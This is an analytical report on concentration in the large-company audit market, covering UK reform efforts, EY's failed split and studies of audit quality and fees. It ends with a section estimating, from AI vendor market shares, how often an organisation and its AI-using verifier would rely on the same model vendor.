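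The evidence on audit quality is mixed. In *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) looked at abnormal accruals, which are non-cash accounting entries that change reported profit and that the company's circumstances do not explain. French companies with one Big Four auditor had smaller profit-raising abnormal accruals than companies with none, and companies with two had the smallest. This suggests that which firms a company pairs may matter as much as having two, though careful companies may be more likely to choose two large firms. In Sweden, where joint audit was voluntary, Zerni, Haapamäki, Järvinen and Niemi (2012) found that companies with joint auditors had better accounts and paid higher fees, but careful companies may also have been more likely to choose joint audits.

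None of this directly tests the CMA's plan, which required a challenger in most joint audits and aimed to improve the market over many years. The French evidence supports the CMA's claim that joint audits can give challengers experience with large clients, but gives less support to the claim that audits will be better. Some French companies have two Big Four auditors, which shows why the CMA wanted to require that one of the two be a challenger.

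### What became of the British plan

In 2022 the British government backed a weaker version, "managed shared audit", under which a challenger would audit some of a FTSE 350 company's subsidiaries, while a Big Four firm could keep responsibility for the group's accounts. This required a new law, which Parliament never passed.

The new law was also meant to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA). John Kingman had recommended such a body in a 2018 review of the FRC, and the Conservative government accepted the idea in March 2019. Labour promised a draft bill in July 2024. City AM's *King's Speech* reported that the bill would include a regime to oversee the audit market, protect against conflicts of interest at audit firms and make sure companies could get a good audit. A year later ministers said they would not publish the draft in that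 session of Parliament.

They abandoned it on 19 January 2026. In a letter to the House of Commons business committee, McDougall (2026), the minister for small businesses, gave three reasons:

- Some of the reforms would raise costs for business, and the government preferred to cut them.
- Audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion, so major reform was less pressing.
- Parliament had little time.

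The second reason is partly right, since inspection results at the Big Four have improved. But it does not address choice, and the FRC itself had found little change in supply. In *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill accepted that the FRC had reformed itself considerably and addressed more than half of Kingman's recommendations, but argued that its remaining problems lay in its legal powers, which only Parliament could change. The FRC depends on voluntary contributions for nearly 40 per cent of its income, can take enforcement action against company directors only if they belong to the accountancy profession, and lacks powers to promote competition in the audit market.

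The bill may not have done much for competition even if it had passed. AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* notes that it contained only a fraction of what the reviews after Carillion had proposed. The more important loss was probably the power it would have given the regulator to act later if persuasion failed. A week before the announcement, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, had urged ministers to legislate in "peacetime", before another scandal. Afterwards, City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* quoted him welcoming the government's remaining promise to put the FRC on a full statutory footing. McDougall's letter set no date for that and said only that it would happen when parliamentary time allows.

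The government turned to company reporting instead. In September 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth*, a consultation that closed on 30 November. According to Slaughter and May's *Modernising corporate reporting key points for sustainability practitioners*, the outcome is due by the end of May 2027, and Parliament would then have to amend the law. Ministers have also held back from giving the FRC more formal authority outside audit. In letters released on 27 November, the Treasury said it wanted the FRC to keep regulating actuaries on a voluntary basis (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge*).

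Some of the CMA's other proposals went ahead without legislation. The FRC wrote a minimum standard for how audit committees should select and oversee auditors, and by late 2024 it had found some evidence that committees had begun to use it. It also issued guidance on how large audit firms should plan for their own failure, and rehearsed such a failure with the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the business department. The rehearsal should make a collapse less chaotic, but the failed firm's clients would still have to find new auditors among the remaining firms.

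### Operational separation

The Big Four agreed in 2020 to separate their UK audit practices from their other work and finished a three-year transition in 2024. The FRC judged all four "materially compliant" for their 2025 financial years. It now plans to fully review two firms each year, while the other two confirm that they still comply. This saves effort, but each firm goes a year without a full external review of its compliance.

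The FRC credits separation with better audits and a clearer focus on audit culture. Inspection results at the four firms improved over the same years, but the FRC was also inspecting them closely and the firms were spending more on staff and quality systems. Results at Forvis Mazars, which was not part of the agreement, also trended upward over five years, despite a fall in the latest results. BDO, also outside the agreement, did not improve in the same way. With so few firms and so many changes at once, it is hard to tell how much separation contributed.

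Operational separation does not give companies more choice of auditor. The audit and consulting practices still belong to one firm, so a consulting contract can still disqualify that firm from an audit. The CMA had proposed joint audit to widen choice, but ministers did not adopt it.

### Why EY failed to split itself

EY nearly went much further voluntarily. In September 2022, its global leaders proposed splitting the network into an audit partnership and a publicly traded consulting company. The plan, known as Project Everest, had a commercial motive. EY audited Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, so independence rules restricted what its consultants could sell to them or develop with them. A separate consulting company would not face those restrictions.

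EY's plan to split its consulting business from its audit business collapsed in April 2023, before partners could vote, when the leaders of its American firm refused to proceed. The main dispute was over tax specialists. The consultants wanted most of the tax practice because it was profitable and would help the new consulting company grow. Senior auditors in the United States wanted to keep more of it because they needed tax experts to check complicated accounts and worried that the audit business would be too weak without the income. EY is a network of national partnerships, so its global leaders could not force the American firm, the largest in the network, to take part.

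The Big Four had made the same argument about specialists to the CMA, but at EY it came from auditors negotiating over their own future. That makes it more credible as a practical concern, though they also had money at stake. The fear that an audit firm would be the poorer half may have been exaggerated, at least in Britain. The FRC reported that EY's UK audit income grew by 14 per cent in 2024 while its other income fell by 5 per cent. However, one year in one country is not much evidence, and an audit-only firm would still have to hire tax experts or buy their time from another firm.

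If EY had split, its auditors could have competed to audit companies that its former consultants advised, which operational separation does not allow. A government that wants to impose such a split, as Australia is considering, would first have to decide how many of the specialists go with the auditors, the question that divided EY's partners.

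## Does a concentrated audit market produce worse audits?

Most attempts to weaken the Big Four's dominance of large audits have failed. That matters less if the four firms do good audits, and several studies suggest they do. Other researchers have found that auditors are more lenient where they have fewer competitors. The evidence on fees is somewhat clearer and suggests concentration has raised them only slightly, if at all.

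### Why fewer rivals could hurt or help

The main worry about a concentrated market is that a poor auditor keeps clients that have no better alternative, so it has less reason to spend money on training or extra checks.

The opposing argument is that large auditors have more to lose. DeAngelo, who defined audit quality as the chance of both finding and reporting an error, made this argument in the same 1981 paper. A firm that gets 20 per cent of its fees from one client may give in to keep that client, while a firm that gets only 1 per cent can afford to lose it and would put the other 99 per cent at risk by approving false accounts. This supports having large firms more directly than having few, since ten large auditors would each have plenty to lose. But in a market of a given size, fewer firms means larger ones.

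Competition can also raise or lower what an honest report costs the auditor. Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang (2008), in *Audit Market Competition and Audit Quality*, explain why with a model by Chaney, Jeter and Shaw. Simplified, the expected cost of an honest report is the auditor's profit from the client multiplied by the chance that the client leaves over it. Suppose the auditor earns £1 million from a client that has few alternatives and so only a 10 per cent chance of leaving. An honest report then costs the auditor £100,000 on average. If new rivals cut the profit to £400,000 but raise the chance of leaving to 50 per cent, the cost doubles to £200,000. If they cut the profit to £100,000 with the same 50 per cent chance, the cost falls to £50,000. So we can't tell from theory alone whether more competition makes auditors more willing to report honestly.

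Research on other industries is also divided. Kallapur and colleagues cite Rose (1990), who found that more profitable airlines were safer. Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, cite Mazzeo (2003), who found better airline service where there was more competition. They could both be right if competition mainly improves what customers can see, since passengers notice a late flight but not skimped maintenance. The same may be true of auditing, because companies choosing an auditor know the fee but are poor judges of the audit.

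### Do companies pay more?

In its 2008 study of the American market, the GAO tested whether concentration raises audit prices. It ran about 100 versions of a regression (a statistical model that separates the effects of several factors) on listed companies' audit fees, using up to 43,239 annual observations from 2000 to 2006. It measured concentration by calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of audit firms' shares for each industry and year. Its preferred versions followed each company over time to test whether its fee rose when its industry's audit market became more concentrated. This kept lasting differences between companies, such as how complicated they are, from distorting the result.

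After allowing for company size, losses, restatements and new regulation, the GAO found that concentration had no significant effect on audit fees across all companies. Some versions of its model showed a small effect for large companies, whose fees rose by about 0.5 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in the concentration index. Andersen's collapse raised the index by about 18 per cent, which implies a fee increase of less than 1 per cent. By comparison, the internal control reviews that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced raised fees by roughly 45 per cent. The small effect of concentration disappeared when the GAO ran the model on large companies alone.

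The GAO found that auditors with a larger share of an industry charged more. Its estimates imply that a firm with 22 per cent of an industry's fees charged about 2.5 per cent more than one with 20 per cent. The GAO thought expertise was a more likely explanation than market power, because the same premium appeared among small clients, where many firms compete. It acknowledged that this interpretation depends on the market for small clients being competitive. The consultancy Oxera had seen a similar pattern in Britain in 2006 and taken it as a sign of market power. Market share is also a poor measure of expertise because, as Minutti Meza points out, a firm can know an industry well while auditing little of it, for instance by advising companies there or hiring experts from rivals.

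The regression also can't show what fees would be in a market of eight or ten equal firms. In 2006 no industry in the GAO's data had an index below 2,000, the score for a market of five equal firms, so the GAO was comparing concentrated markets with slightly more concentrated ones. It warned that finding no evidence of uncompetitive prices does not prove that prices are competitive.

Comparisons between cities suggest a somewhat stronger link. Kallapur and colleagues found no significant relationship between concentration and fees in their 2008 draft. The 2010 version, *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality*, adjusted for local accountants' wages, which tend to be higher in big cities, where concentration is lower. With that adjustment, fees were higher in more concentrated cities on two of the three measures, and weakly so on the third.

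### Conflicting results from American cities

Outsiders cannot observe an audit, so researchers infer its quality from the company's accounts. Many use abnormal accruals (unexplained non-cash entries), on the theory that a strict auditor leaves managers less room to adjust profits. Several teams have compared American metropolitan areas, treating each as a separate market because companies mostly use a nearby audit office. Kallapur and colleagues cite a finding that 82 per cent of companies had an auditor in their own metropolitan area.

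In both versions of their paper, Kallapur and colleagues found that companies in areas with more concentrated audit markets had better accounts. In the 2008 draft, they used 25,021 annual observations from 2000 to 2005 and measured the size of abnormal accruals, whether they raised or lowered profit, and how well accruals matched the cash that companies received and paid. The results held when the researchers tried to rule out that good auditors had caused the concentration by attracting more clients.

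Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They found more restatements due to misapplied accounting rules in areas with more competition between auditors. A restatement is stronger evidence of a bad audit than an unusual accrual, because the company has admitted the error. But restatements include only errors that someone has found. New auditors sometimes uncover their predecessors' mistakes, so if companies with few alternatives change auditors less often, more of their errors may stay hidden.

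Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, found the opposite. They studied companies from 2003 to 2009 whose profits would have fallen short of analysts' forecasts without abnormal accruals. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it is heading for 97 cents. Its managers then lower their estimate of how many customers will fail to pay their bills, which adds four cents. The new estimate may be right, but a sceptical auditor would ask for evidence. Such companies were more likely to reach the forecast in areas where the audit market was more concentrated. In a separate test on a wider set of companies, narrowly beating the forecast was more common, relative to narrowly missing it, where concentration was higher.

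Both findings could be true. Kallapur and colleagues looked at accruals across all kinds of companies, while Boone and colleagues focused on cases where managers badly wanted a few more cents of earnings per share. An auditor could hold most accounts to a high standard and still give way when a client cares most about the result. That would be consistent with both papers, though neither tested it directly.

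### Dominance by four firms, or by one or two

Francis and colleagues distinguished the Big Four's joint share of all audits in a country from how unequally the four divide their clients. The two are almost unrelated, though people often lump them together when they call an audit market concentrated. The four firms can dominate a country together while remaining evenly matched, or one of them can hold most of a modest joint share.

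Francis and colleagues used 55,408 annual observations from 42 countries between 1999 and 2007, all from clients of the Big Four or of Andersen before it collapsed. The Big Four's combined share ranged from 17 per cent of listed companies in China to 93 per cent in Hungary. The researchers counted smaller accruals and a greater readiness to report losses as signs of good accounts, since managers prefer to avoid losses.

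| Sign in the accounts | Where the Big Four's joint share was high | Where one or two of the four dominated |
|---|---|---|
| Total accruals | 9.8% smaller | 3.8% larger |
| Abnormal accruals | 7.3% smaller | 3.8% larger |
| Likelihood of reporting a profit | 2.6% lower | 1.1% higher |

The accrual figures show the difference between countries and industries near the top of the range and those near the bottom, as a percentage of the average size of total accruals. The profit figures compare values one standard deviation above and below the average. The differences are all modest, but they consistently suggest that accounts are better where the four firms have a large combined share and worse where that share is divided unequally among them. Where one firm led by a wide margin, the accounts of the smallest firm's clients were no better than those of the leader's clients, so the problem seems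 to affect the whole market.

Countries also differ in law, culture and accounting rules, so Francis and colleagues compared each country mainly with itself, across industries and years. This removes the effect of any difference that stays constant. Auditor records after 2004 were unreliable, so they assumed that companies kept their 2004 auditor until 2007. The results were similar when they excluded those years.

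The Big Four are less evenly matched within single British industries than across the FTSE 350, where their nearly equal shares of fees make Britain look well placed on these results. The match within industries matters because a bank, for example, needs an auditor that knows banks. In the data of Francis and colleagues, the Big Four's share of the average British industry was as concentrated as if about 2.4 equal firms had divided it. In the United States, Andersen's collapse may have narrowed choice within industries further. *Have second tier auditors impacted auditor concentration* cites a 2011 study by Dunn and co-authors, who found that an industry's four largest audit clients became more likely to share auditors after the collapse.

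### Are large firms more competent?

If the Big Four do better audits, their dominance may be worth accepting. American inspectors find far fewer serious deficiencies in Big Four audits than in those of BDO or Grant Thornton, and many older studies found that Big Four clients had better accounts. However, companies and auditors choose each other, which makes the results of those studies hard to interpret.

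Suppose 2 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones have to restate their accounts, whoever audits them. If 80 per cent of the Big Four's clients are careful, 3.6 per cent will restate. If half of a challenger's clients are careful, 6 per cent will. The Big Four then look better even though the choice of auditor makes no difference.

Li, McNichols and Raghunandan (2025), in *Two-Sided Matching in the Audit Market*, modeled how auditors and clients choose each other, including on traits that researchers cannot see. Big Four clients had fewer serious restatements and fewer serious exchanges with the SEC about their accounts, but this advantage shrank or disappeared once the researchers accounted for the matching. *Is Audit Quality Different for Big 4 and Mid-Tier Auditors?* (2009) compared clients from 2003 to 2006 and suggested that mid-sized firms could replace the Big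 Four without a loss of quality for clients that could realistically use either.

That qualification matters because few mid-sized firms could realistically audit a multinational bank. This research also doesn't invalidate the inspection results, since inspectors read the audit files and judge the work itself. The Big Four probably owe some of their apparent advantage to their clients but keep a real advantage in complex audits.

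The most detailed recent evidence comes from Ciconte and Kitto's *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market*, first posted in 2020 and published in November 2025. They used confidential data on what audit firms actually earned for their hours. The data covered the Big Four's audits of SEC-registered companies from 2008 to 2016, according to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* Ciconte and Kitto measured competition by how long unusually high profits lasted rather than by the number of firms, because in a competitive market a rival should soon offer to do a very profitable audit for less. They then compared the persistence of profits with hours worked, restatements, inspection findings and abnormal accruals.

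High profits persisted, both on individual audits and at particular offices, which suggests that competition was weak. Kitto and Ciconte's earlier working paper identified concentration as a key reason. Yet auditors worked fewer hours and did better audits where profits lasted longest.

Ciconte and Kitto are cautious about claiming that weak competition causes better audits. Ciconte's explanation is that some auditors develop skills that competitors can't easily copy, so clients stay and profits last. In that case, skill produces the profits, the good audits and the lack of competition. The study is reassuring about the offices that earn steady profits, but it gives less reason to think that removing a competitor would make any auditor more skilful.

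### Will the auditor stand up to the client?

An auditor competent enough to find an error may still not report it. The forecast study by Boone and colleagues is probably the best evidence that concentration makes auditors less likely to report the errors they find, because a profit just above the target isn't hard to notice. They attributed their results to complacency among auditors who face little competition.

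Competition can also make audits worse, because a company with many auditors to choose from can look for one who will agree with it. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition*, studied auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. They found that companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions, mainly in competitive markets. Among companies that dismissed their auditor, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came late in the reporting period. By then, the auditor may already have hinted at its opinion.

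Kallapur and colleagues describe two studies, with conflicting results, of how rules on seeking clients affected audits. Jeter and Shaw found in 1995 that auditors became more likely to qualify their opinions once they could solicit clients freely, which suggests that competition did not make them less willing to challenge clients. In 2000, Hackenbrack and co-authors found indirect signs of better audits where rules restricted bidding. Clients there hired larger and more specialised auditors and were more likely to win recognition for good reporting.

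In the years just before the CMA's 2019 study, KPMG had the weakest inspection results of Britain's Big Four, yet its share of audit fees held steady or rose. In 2024 its share of FTSE 350 fees was still level with Deloitte's. Critics of concentration would expect this, because a company that has ruled out two of the other three firms cannot easily leave a weak auditor.

There are other possible explanations. Large companies put their audits out to tender only about once a decade, so a bad inspection takes years to affect market share. A firm that corrects its methods may also spend more hours on each audit and charge for them, which would raise its fees even if it won no new clients. And audit committees may not give inspections much weight. When Doxey and colleagues asked American committee members to choose between hypothetical auditors, a firm's inspection record was not what mattered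 most. KPMG's case shows that a large firm can have poor inspection results without losing much business, but it doesn't prove that concentration is the reason.

### Why city results may not apply to a whole country

Most American studies compare places that differ in local concentration but share the same four national firms. A Big Four office in a small city uses the same brand, software and training as one in New York, and a scandal in either can damage the whole firm. So evidence from cities where one office has most of the clients can't be applied directly to a country where one firm does.

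The local data also vary less than they seem to. In the 2008 draft by Kallapur and colleagues, 36 of the 136 metropolitan areas had no Big Five firm, and many of those had a single small auditor. But about 90 per cent of the observations came from the 40 areas where all five large firms were present. The results therefore mostly describe how audit quality varies with how evenly the same large firms divide a city's market. They provide little evidence about what happens when one of those firms ceases to exist, and Kallapur and colleagues warned against using them to predict that.

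Competition may also improve audits only up to a point, then harm them. Nam Ho's doctoral dissertation, *Competition in the Market for Assurance Services* (2019), found the best audits in markets with an intermediate level of competition. If that is right, adding a rival could improve audits where one firm dominates and harm them where many firms already compete for the same clients. Studies that fit a straight line to data from both kinds of market could then find that competition helps, harms or has no effect. Under this pattern, another rival would probably improve the audits of Britain's largest companies, which have only one or two eligible firms each.

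### What would companies lose if another firm disappeared?

No country has tested a large audit market with three big firms, so economists have had to simulate one. Gerakos and Syverson (2015), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, used American companies' actual choices to estimate how much they value each of the Big Four. In their model, the benefit to company $i$ of hiring auditor $j$ is

$$U_{ij} = \delta_j - \alpha \ln p_{ij} + \beta_{ij}x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

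Here $\delta_j$ is the auditor's general appeal and $p_{ij}$ is its fee. The term $x_{ij}$ covers how well the company and auditor suit each other, given the company's size, industry and foreign sales and how long the two have worked together. The last term covers everything the researchers cannot observe. Each company chooses among the Big Four and a combined group of all other firms, and picks the option with the highest total.

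If companies often choose a more expensive auditor over a cheaper one, they must value something else about it. Gerakos and Syverson used a model to express that preference in money, then worked out how much compensation companies would need if they lost one of their options. Nobody knows what a company would have paid an auditor it did not hire, so they predicted those fees from what similar companies paid.

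They estimated that the loss of one Big Four firm would cost American listed companies $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion in lost choice, or 13 to 16 per cent of the $11 billion those companies paid for audits in 2010. Weaker competition could also raise fees by $470 million to $580 million a year, or 4 to 5 per cent. This predicted rise is much larger than the GAO's model implied for Andersen's collapse, but going from four firms to three is a bigger change than going from five to four.

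Gerakos and Syverson acknowledge in their 2013 working paper that their estimates leave out private companies, other countries and non-audit services, all of which would add to the cost. Their model also lets every company choose from all four firms. A company with only two eligible auditors would have a 50% chance of losing one of them and being left with no choice, so the average probably understates the harm to the largest and most complicated clients. The paper carries a notice that at least one author had a financial relationship potentially relevant to the research.

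The model also measures only what companies want from an auditor, which may include leniency. If the most lenient of the four firms disappeared, its clients would count that as a loss, but investors who rely on those clients' accounts might be better off.

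## How likely is a verifier to use the same AI vendor as the organisation it checks?

An auditor that owns no shares in a company and sells it nothing else may still rely on the same AI model. If an organisation and its verifier had each picked one vendor at random in September 2026, weighted by each vendor's share of business spending, they would have picked the same one about 41 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher unless verifiers try to avoid a match, because companies that do similar work tend to prefer the same models. But a verifier that wants a different model can usually buy one.

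### Who supplies the models

A business that builds AI into its systems usually connects them to a vendor's model through an application programming interface (API) and pays by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic received 55 per cent of business spending on APIs in 2026, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent, according to *2026* (2026), an annual report on the market by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Anthropic. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent. The report draws on a poll of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

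An earlier survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, instead put OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z polled 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million and has invested in OpenAI. Neither firm is a neutral source, since each has invested in the company it ranked first, though much of the gap may be because the surveys cover different periods and different kinds of company.

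Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for American businesses, counts how many of its customers pay each AI vendor. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 per cent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. These figures count customers rather than spending, and 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the audit market, too, shares of clients differ from shares of fees. An AI-run organisation would be a very heavy user, so shares of spending are probably the better guide to which vendor it would choose.

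Ramp's data also miss free tools and purchases made elsewhere, and a payment does not prove that anyone uses the product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Large companies often buy models on negotiated contracts or through cloud companies (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The lead can also change quickly, according to Marshall. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, weekly spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in September for the first time since February 2024.

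The main alternative is an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines. Menlo Ventures estimates that such models (it calls them open-source) handle 19 per cent of business usage but receive only 4 per cent of the spending. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Chinese developers receive 89 per cent of what American businesses spend on open-weight models, and one model family, Moonshot's Kimi, receives 61 per cent. The squared shares of the five listed families add up to about 4,125, so the open-weight segment is about as concentrated as the whole market.

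So far, no more than 6.4 per cent of businesses that pay for AI use models such as Kimi, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. A verifier that ran Kimi would therefore share a vendor with very few of the organisations it checked. That would be an advantage, provided Kimi was good enough for the work and the verifier's clients accepted a Chinese model.

### Cloud companies as resellers and investors

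An organisation and its verifier can use the same AI model but buy it from different companies. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) explains that Microsoft can build OpenAI's models into its own products and resell them through its cloud service, Azure, and that it has access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service but has no comparable rights to the technology. An organisation could buy Claude from Amazon while its verifier bought it directly from Anthropic, and their contracts would show different suppliers. A rule requiring both to disclose their AI suppliers would therefore have to cover the model as well as the seller.

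The cloud companies also own parts of the model developers. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over details of their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

| Partnership | Publicly reported investment |
|---|---|
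| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion |

In return, the cloud companies received large stakes in the developers and some rights to share in their revenue. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services, and some agreements gave the investor exclusive or preferential treatment. The FTC staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the investors sensitive information about their partners' technology, finances and customers. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The FTC's data end in September 2024, and OpenAI has since gained more freedom to use other clouds.

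These stakes make it harder for a verifier to be independent. If the reporter runs on Claude and the verifier switches to Google's Gemini, the verifier's model may make different mistakes, but the verifier is now paying a company that profits when Anthropic does well. If we treat Google and Anthropic as one group because of that stake, the chance that two randomly chosen customers pay the same group rises from 41 to 51 per cent. That overstates the tie, since Google owns only part of Anthropic and competes with it.

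On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Azure, the two largest cloud providers in the EU, were "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on powerful platforms. Both fell short of the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, 2026, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*). The Commission planned a final decision for November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*) but had not announced one by 6 December (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*).

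Open-weight models could also become more dependent on one company. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform through which developers distribute such models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal could tie those developers to Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware. Breaking such ties could make it easier to switch suppliers but would not by itself create another leading model.

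### The chance of a match

Suppose vendor $i$ has a share $s_i$ of the market, written as a fraction, and that reporter and verifier each choose one vendor without regard to the other's choice. The chance that both choose vendor $i$ is $s_i \times s_i$. They match if this happens with any of the vendors, so the total chance is

$$P(\text{match}) = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2 = \frac{\text{HHI}}{10{,}000}$$

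So the HHI, which uses percentages instead of fractions, also measures how often two independent customers end up with the same supplier.

If four vendors have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the verifier and the organisation choose independently in line with those shares, the chance of a match is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30 per cent. Four equal vendors would give 25 per cent, so most of the risk in this example comes from having only four vendors, and their unequal sizes add just 5 percentage points. With ten equal vendors, the chance would be 10 per cent.

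The table applies the formula to data from three sources. Where a source does not break down the smaller vendors, the table gives a range whose low end ignores them and whose high end treats them as a single vendor.

| Source and measure | Shares of the vendors named | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, API spending, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 41% |
| Menlo Ventures, API spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 28–29% |
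| The Decoder, spending that large companies expected for 2026 | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 35–36% |
| Marshall, main platform for running AI agents, August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | 18–28% |

The surveys disagree about which vendor leads, but this doesn't affect the result, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the shares. If Anthropic and OpenAI swapped shares in the first row, the chance would still be 41 per cent. Marshall's figure is the lowest, but it comes from only 162 organisations, mostly mid-sized, and a company can run one vendor's model on another's platform.

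Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to turn the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic into a three-way race. Even if three vendors split the whole market equally, a verifier and the organisation it checks would still use the same one 33 per cent of the time.

The chance of a match also depends heavily on which vendor the reporter uses. With the 2026 spending shares, a verifier that picks at random has a 55 per cent chance of matching a reporter that uses Anthropic, but only a 9 per cent chance of matching one that uses Google. In about three quarters of all matches, both sides would use Anthropic. A weakness in the most popular model could therefore affect far more pairs than a similar weakness in another model.

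Verifiers as a group may also have different preferences from reporters. If $r_i$ is vendor $i$'s share among reporters and $v_i$ its share among verifiers, the chance of a match becomes

$$P(\text{match}) = r_1v_1 + r_2v_2 + \dots + r_nv_n$$

If verifiers gave 55 per cent of their business to OpenAI and 31 per cent to Anthropic, the reverse of the split among reporters, the chance that a verifier and its reporter share a vendor would fall from 41 to 35 per cent. A general difference in preferences reduces the chance only a little, but a verifier can bring it to zero by looking up the reporter's vendor and picking another.

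### When each side uses several vendors

Many companies pay more than one AI vendor. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a March 2026 survey of about 500 respondents in which 56 per cent of businesses used OpenAI, 48 per cent Claude and 40 per cent Gemini. These figures add up to 144 per cent, so many businesses must have used at least two.

Ramp's data suggest the same. In October, 56.8 per cent of its customers paid for AI. Since 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both, about half of those that paid for AI. Kharazian had earlier reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 per cent of businesses paid both, up from 8 per cent a year before. He thought some might be trying a second vendor before settling on one, but the overlap has grown since.

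Using several vendors makes some overlap much more likely. If there are $n$ equally popular vendors, the reporter uses $a$ of them and the verifier uses $b$, the chance that they share at least one is

$$P(\text{overlap}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-a}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

A verifier shares an AI vendor with the organisation it checks unless all of the verifier's vendors are ones the organisation does not use. Suppose each picks two of four vendors at random. The verifier has six possible pairs, and only one avoids both of the organisation's vendors, so the chance of overlap is five in six. If each used three of the four, overlap would be certain.

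The chance may be about as high among Ramp's customers. If every business that paid for AI paid Anthropic, OpenAI or both, then roughly 50 per cent paid both, 29 per cent paid only Anthropic and 21 per cent paid only OpenAI. Two of these businesses picked at random would share at least one of the two vendors 88 per cent of the time. In the other 12 per cent of cases, one pays only Anthropic and the other pays only OpenAI.

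A verifier and a reporter that share a vendor may not use it for the same piece of work. In the four-vendor example, if each side splits its tasks evenly and at random between its two vendors, the chance that the same vendor's model both writes and checks a particular figure is still only 25 per cent. In five cases out of six, the verifier has at least one vendor that the reporter does not use, and it could avoid matches altogether by sending every check to that vendor. To do this, it needs to know which model produced each figure, or at least which vendors the reporter uses.

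### Why real choices are not independent

Companies do not choose AI vendors at random. Menlo Ventures concludes that spending goes to the more capable models, and a reporting organisation and its verifier need similar capabilities, such as reading contracts and reconciling accounts. If one model is clearly the best at accounting and both sides want the best, they will always choose the same vendor, however small its share of the wider market.

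Differences between industries have the same effect, but milder. Suppose vendor A has 80 per cent of the business in banking and 20 per cent in retail, vendor B has the rest, and the two industries are the same size. Each vendor then has half the market, and the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of a match. But if verifiers specialise by industry and choose vendors in the same proportions as their clients, the chance is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. Shares for the whole market will therefore understate the chance of a match when industries favour different vendors and verifiers follow the preferences of the industry they check.

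Convenience also makes a shared vendor more likely. A verifier can more easily examine an agent's records if it already works with the same vendor's tools, and the organisation it checks may prefer a verifier that does. Audit firms help create this overlap by advising companies on which AI to buy. Even when an audit firm isn't allowed to advise its own client, a competitor may have installed the model that the firm and its client both use.

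Independence rules can make a shared vendor less likely if regulators or audit committees start to ask which vendors verifiers use. A verifier that already pays two vendors could switch between them fairly cheaply, though it would have to test its methods on both models and might have to use the weaker one for some clients.

### The Big Four's alliances

Three of the Big Four have announced alliances with Anthropic. Deloitte did so in October 2025 and planned to make Claude available to more than 470,000 people. PwC and KPMG followed in May 2026. PwC also works with OpenAI and in 2024 became the first company to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. EY's main AI alliance is with Microsoft.

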